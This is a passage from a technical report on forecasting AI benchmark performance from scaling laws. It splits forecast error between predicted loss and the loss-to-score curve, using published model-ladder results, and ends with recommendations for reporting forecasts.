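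Epoch researchers' own forecasts also differ from the model's. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. The description of the April 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* puts Besiroglu's expected date at 2045 or later, at least 16 years after the model's latest median. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to cause rapid economic growth within 10 to 15 years, while Ege Erdil expected it to take at least 30. The summary attributes their disagreement to how hard it will be to build AI that can act on its own over long periods, an ability that the Direct Approach does not measure separately. The person who posted the summary had not heard the podcast, so its details are uncertain.

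## Measuring how much forecast error each step adds

Once a large model has been trained, its developer can measure its loss and benchmark score, then calculate how many points of the forecast's error came from the predicted loss and how many came from the curve used to convert loss into a score. Nobody can work out which step of the Direct Approach adds the most error, because nobody has measured a reader's slowdown or the true entropy of human text.

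### How an error in loss becomes an error in score

A small error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by roughly the size of the error times the slope of the curve at that point. The curve's own error comes on top:

score error ≈ slope × loss error + curve error

The curve error is the translation error from the weakest-link claim, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true loss. For a sigmoid, the slope is a × k × s × (1 − s), where s is the fraction of the way the score has risen from chance to the ceiling. The curve is steepest halfway up, where the slope is a × k / 4. The table shows how much score error a loss error of 0.05 causes on curve A from the section on fitting (a = 0.75, k = 5).

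| True loss | Score | Cost of a loss error of 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 36.1% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 49.1% | 4.1 |
| 0.65 (midpoint) | 62.5% | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 88.9% | 2.4 |

Suppose the curve is typically off by 2 points. At a loss of 1.2, where the score is close to chance, the curve adds more error than the loss forecast, but at the midpoint the loss forecast adds more than twice as much as the curve. The step that adds more error can therefore change as models improve, even on one benchmark with one fitted curve.

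If the two errors are independent, their typical sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 4.7 and 2 points give a total of 5.1. Eliminating the curve error would only reduce that total to 4.7 points. The errors may not be independent, though, because both fits use the same small models, and a difference between those models and the large one can push both errors in the same direction.

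The rule works only for small errors, because the slope changes along the curve. If the predicted loss is 1.0 and the true loss is 0.7, the rule gives a miss of 14 points, but the score on curve A is almost 22 points above the forecast.

### Splitting the ladder's errors

For their 7-billion-parameter target, Bhagia and colleagues report the error in the predicted task loss, the error in the score when they put the true task loss into the fitted curve, and the error of the whole forecast. These figures are enough to split each forecast's error between the two steps. In the table, the curve error is the score error with the true loss, and the next column shows how much the forecast changes when the predicted loss is used instead. Where the paper doesn't give an error's direction, the table uses the direction that agrees with the published loss error and the slope of the curve.

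| Benchmark | Curve error (points) | Added by the loss forecast (points) | Directions | Total miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4.7 | 5.7 | Same | 10.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.8 | 4.2 | Same | 8.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.1 | 1.1 | Same | 5.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.7 | 3.8 | Opposite | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 0.3 | Same | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 2.8 | 4.0 | Opposite | 1.2 |
| PIQA | 1.9 | 1.1 | Opposite | 0.8 |
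| MMLU | 0.1 | 0.7 | Opposite | 0.6 |

On ARC-Challenge, the predicted task loss was 7.0% too high, or about 0.05 bits per byte. The fitted curve has a slope of about 1.15 there, so the rule gives an error of about 6 points, close to the 5.7 in the table. The curve itself added another 4.7 points of error, which would have remained even with a perfect loss forecast. Both errors made the benchmark forecast too low.

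OpenBookQA is the clearest case of a weak curve for converting loss to benchmark score. The loss forecast was only 1.3% off, and the curve accounts for about 4.1 of the 5.2 points of forecast error. Some of that may be noise, since a score on 500 questions has a sampling error of about 2 points.

On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was 11.7% too low, one of the worst loss forecasts in the study, but this added only 3.8 points of error to the predicted score because the curve from loss to score is shallow. Where each benchmark's curve is steepest, a loss error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted score by about 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on HellaSwag. An 11.7% error in HellaSwag's loss would have added at least 10 points of error.

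The Social IQa forecast was accurate partly by luck. Given the true loss, the curve would have put the score 2.8 points too high. But the predicted loss was too high, which lowered the forecast by 4.0 points and left it 1.2 points too low. Without the error in the predicted loss, Social IQa would not have been among the four tests that Bhagia and colleagues predicted to within two points.

The curve error is larger on three tests and the loss error on five. Over all eight, the root-mean-square error is 2.9 points for the curve and 3.2 for the loss forecast. By the definition at the start, translation was therefore not the weakest link for this target, but the difference is too small to mean much, and without CommonsenseQA both figures are about 3.1. Knowing the true loss would have reduced the average miss from 3.8 points to 2.4, so each step accounts for a substantial part of the total.

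The result also depends on which benchmarks the group kept. It excluded two as too noisy, including WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, the curve missed by 23.7% of the score when given the true loss, but the full forecast, which used the forecast loss, missed by only 8.9%. The error in the loss forecast must therefore have cancelled much of the curve's error. Including WinoGrande would have raised both averages.

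The average error in the predicted task loss was 6.6% for the 13-billion-parameter target, up from 5.2% for the smaller one. The curve's average error when given the true loss fell slightly, from 3.7% to 3.5% of the score. This fits the idea that the loss forecast gets worse faster than the curve as the extrapolation gets longer, but two targets from one model family aren't enough to establish it.

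### Where the loss forecast ends and the translation begins

The split above counts predicting task loss as part of the loss forecast. It could also count as part of the translation, because a model's loss on the correct answers to science questions already measures how well it does on science questions. A full chain goes from compute to loss on general text, then to loss on the answers, and then to the score. The share of the error that comes from translation depends on whether translation starts at the loss on general text or the loss on the answers.

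Suppose a scaling law predicts the loss on general text exactly, but the large model is much better at science questions than expected from the small models, and the forecast of its score is six points too low. A forecaster who used general loss would record those six points as translation error, while one who used task loss would record them as an error in the loss forecast.

The ladder study's loss forecasts suggest that this matters in practice. The predicted loss on C4 web text was 2.0% too low for the smaller target and 3.8% too low for the larger one. For the smaller target, the predicted task loss was 13.3% too high on ARC-Easy and 11.7% too low on CommonsenseQA. Percentages of different losses are not strictly comparable, because a small error in general loss can correspond to many benchmark points. But the ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA errors go in opposite directions, so a single error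 in general ability cannot explain both. At least one must come from something specific to the benchmark, which counts as translation error in a forecast that starts from general loss.

The total error also depends on which loss links the two steps. When C4 loss replaced task loss, the forecast error for the smaller target model fell from 10.4 points to 0.9 on ARC-Challenge but rose from 0.6 to 1.1 on MMLU.

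Reducing translation error alone is a poor goal, as the loss over all answer options shows. Given the target models' true losses, curves based on this loss missed by an average of 2.75% of the score, compared with 3.6% for task loss. Its forecasts were still worse, because it varies so little between models that a small error in predicting it produces a large error in the score. On PIQA, a change of 0.01 nats in this loss corresponds to about 8 points in the score. For the larger target model on ARC-Challenge, the forecast was off by 4.7% for this loss and 19.5% for the score.

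### Errors in the scaling law

Whichever loss the forecaster uses, a scaling law predicts it, and the least stable part of that law is the irreducible loss. As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks, so the forecast depends more on the estimate of the irreducible loss. That is why the laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted in 2026 to separate samples of small runs agreed near the data but diverged at larger amounts of compute.

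The effect on a score is easy to calculate for an invented case. Suppose the small models span a hundredfold range of compute, with C running from 1 to 100, and two laws fit them about equally well:

L = 0.60 + 0.60/C^0.10

L = 0.75 + 0.45/C^0.147

The two differ by at most about 0.006 over the small models. The table extends both and converts the resulting losses to scores with curve A.

| Compute relative to the largest small model | Loss, floor of 0.60 | Loss, floor of 0.75 | Gap in score (points) |
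|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.839 | 0.866 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.751 | 0.809 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.695 | 0.780 | 7.6 |

At 100 times the compute, an error of 0.15 in the floor adds about as much forecast error as a typical curve error. At a million times the compute, it adds almost four times as much, not counting any error in the curve.

A wrong estimate of the irreducible loss can also reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range. With a separate irreducible loss for each version, the older design appeared to overtake the newer one at sizes beyond those tested, but with one shared value the newer design stayed ahead. They trusted the comparison near the data, where the newer design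 scaled better, more than either extrapolation.

One of the ladder's fits may have had the same fault. The law for CommonsenseQA has a floor of 0.00, which would mean that a large enough model could predict every correct answer with certainty. People can word an answer in several ways, so the true floor is probably higher. Setting the floor too low would make the predicted loss too low for large models, and the predictions were in fact too low, by 11.7% for the smaller target model and 18.5% for the larger. Other constants in the fit could also have caused these errors, but the zero floor was a reason to doubt the predictions in advance.

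Poor tuning of the small models adds further error. Small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues chose settings at random, only 7.9% of runs with 4-million-parameter models came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. If a researcher tries too few settings, the smallest models will tend to have the most inflated losses, and the fitted law may fall too steeply.

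The group saw no scaling law when it tried only 4 settings at each model size. With 64 it found one that extrapolated poorly, and it got an accurate one only with 256. Most laboratories tune far less, although the ladder's models are larger and probably less sensitive to these settings. The group also worked out how to divide a fixed number of runs between model sizes to minimize the error at the target, but has not yet tried the method.

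### Converting points into months

Someone who wants to know when models will reach a given score needs the error in time. For a small error, this is

error in time ≈ error in score / rate at which the score is rising

An error in the loss forecast shifts the forecast date by the same amount whether the curve is steep or flat. The date error is the score error divided by the rate at which the score rises, and the slope multiplies both, so it cancels. If loss falls by 0.1 a year, a loss error of 0.05 makes the date wrong by six months. An error in the curve itself matters most for dates when scores are still near chance, because they rise slowly there. A curve error of 2 points shifts the date by less than three months at the midpoint of curve A, but by about eleven months at a loss of 1.2, where the score rises by only 2 points a year.

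The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site QbitAI. That is an average of 6.6 points a month, or ten points in about six weeks. If the scores followed a logistic curve through those two values, the rise from 45% to 55% would have taken less than four weeks, and the rise from 1% to 11% more than five months.

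These rates are approximate. The first score is on the original 50 problems and the last is on a corrected set of 43, and part of the rise comes from the corrections. The sets are also so small that ten points is only about four problems.

A forecaster who saw only the bottom of such a curve could have missed the rise. On the logistic curve, the best score three months before the launch would have been about 1.2%. A straight line through that score and the launch score gives about 22% for September 2026 and does not reach 97.6% until more than six years after the launch. The line would have looked reasonable in July 2025 because any curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

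Converting the two errors from benchmark points to time doesn't change their ratio at any one point on a curve, because both are divided by the same rate. But it does change how serious the total error is, since an eight-point miss could mean a delay of three weeks on a test that models are quickly mastering, or several years on one where they have barely started.

### From scores to real-world ability

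The step from a benchmark score to what a model can do at work may add more error than the loss forecast and the curve together. Researchers could measure this error the same way, using a real-world outcome in place of the score.

Suppose a firm wants to forecast the share of its software bugs that a model will fix with code its programmers accept. It forecasts a benchmark score of 70% and assumes that programmers will accept 60% of the code that passes the tests, so it predicts a share of 42%. The model then scores 68%, but programmers accept only 45% of the passing code, so the actual share is about 31%. Of the 11-point error, about 1 point came from the score forecast and about 10 from the assumed acceptance rate.

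These numbers are invented, but such a gap seems realistic. METR reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found that maintainers would have rejected much of it.

Equal gains in score can also differ in practical value. If a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations improves from catching 98% of them to 99.5%, it misses 5 in every 1,000 instead of 20, and a hospital might stop having a pharmacist repeat every check. The same gain from 50% to 51.5% would make no difference to the hospital. But for a mathematician looking for counterexamples that a computer can verify, the most valuable improvement may be from 0% to 2%. A higher score is usually good evidence that a model is better at something close to the test, but it is weak evidence of how much better the model is, and still weaker evidence of how much more useful it is.

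Combining many benchmarks does not solve this. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability from its results on many benchmarks, assuming that every score follows the same kind of S-curve as ability rises. That assumption determines how much ability a one-point gain on the index represents. The index averages out the peculiarities of individual benchmarks, but nobody has calibrated it against work that people want done.

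Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Benchmark makers need tasks that a computer can grade, so the instructions are usually complete and the task ends when the model gives an answer. An employee often has to find out what a client wants, wait for other people, and notice weeks later that something has gone wrong. Two models with the same score could differ greatly at this kind of work, and a forecaster who predicted the score perfectly would not know about the difference.

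In forecasts of real-world ability, the last step probably adds the most error. This conclusion rests mostly on argument and a few comparisons, because hardly anyone has measured both the input and the output of that step for a series of models. Test conditions alone can add more error than the earlier steps. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's best scores in two harnesses is more than three times the ladder's largest error for its 7-billion-parameter target.

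### What a forecast should report

A single predicted score doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. The forecaster should at least give a range that includes the uncertainty in both the predicted loss and the curve fitted to convert loss into a score, since an interval based on the curve alone assumes that the loss is known.

For example, across the eight benchmarks, the ladder's loss forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter target were wrong by 5.2% on average, and its loss-to-score curves were wrong by 3.7% of the score. For the ARC-Challenge forecast of about 51%, the loss error translates to about 4.5 points and the curve error to about 2. If the two are independent, the typical combined error is about 5 points. The actual miss was twice that, which is large but not very surprising. A forecaster could not have known these averages before training the target, but could have estimated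 them by holding out the largest of the small models.

Forecast errors also vary across benchmarks. In the comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, the two-step method with a straight line had an average error of 4.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across benchmarks. The simple direct law had an average error of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.0. The error on a single benchmark may therefore be well above the average. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated prediction intervals, and suggest bootstrapping to produce them.

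Krajewski and colleagues also recommend stating the compute threshold that separates the models used in the fit from the larger ones used to test it, and reporting how often forecasts succeed at different thresholds. The table combines these recommendations with the information a reader would need to work out how much error each step adds.

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
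| The loss, its unit and the validation text | Compare it with other models, and see where the translation begins |
| The sizes, training data and tuning of the small models | Judge whether the large model is likely to follow the same law |
| The compute gap between the small models and the target | Compare the forecast with earlier ones over a similar distance |
| The predicted loss, with a range and the fitted floor | See how much the forecast depends on the irreducible loss |
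| The curve's formula, constants and slope at the predicted loss | Convert an error in loss into points |
| Forecasts from at least one other loss and one other formula | See how much the answer depends on choices the data do not settle |
| The benchmark's version, size, chance level and assumed ceiling | Separate sampling noise and faulty questions from errors in the curve |
| The answer format, harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
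| Any real-world outcome that the score is supposed to indicate, with the evidence | Check the last step separately |

The forecaster should publish all this for every benchmark considered, including those dropped as too noisy, before anyone scores the large model. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the forecaster chose the loss, the formula or the benchmark because it happened to work.

After training, the developer should publish the measured loss and repeat the benchmark forecast using it in place of the predicted loss. A developer that wants to keep its loss secret could instead publish the percentage error in its loss forecast and how many points the benchmark forecast changes for each 1% change in loss. If the loss error is small, these two numbers are enough to estimate how much of the benchmark forecast's error came from each step.
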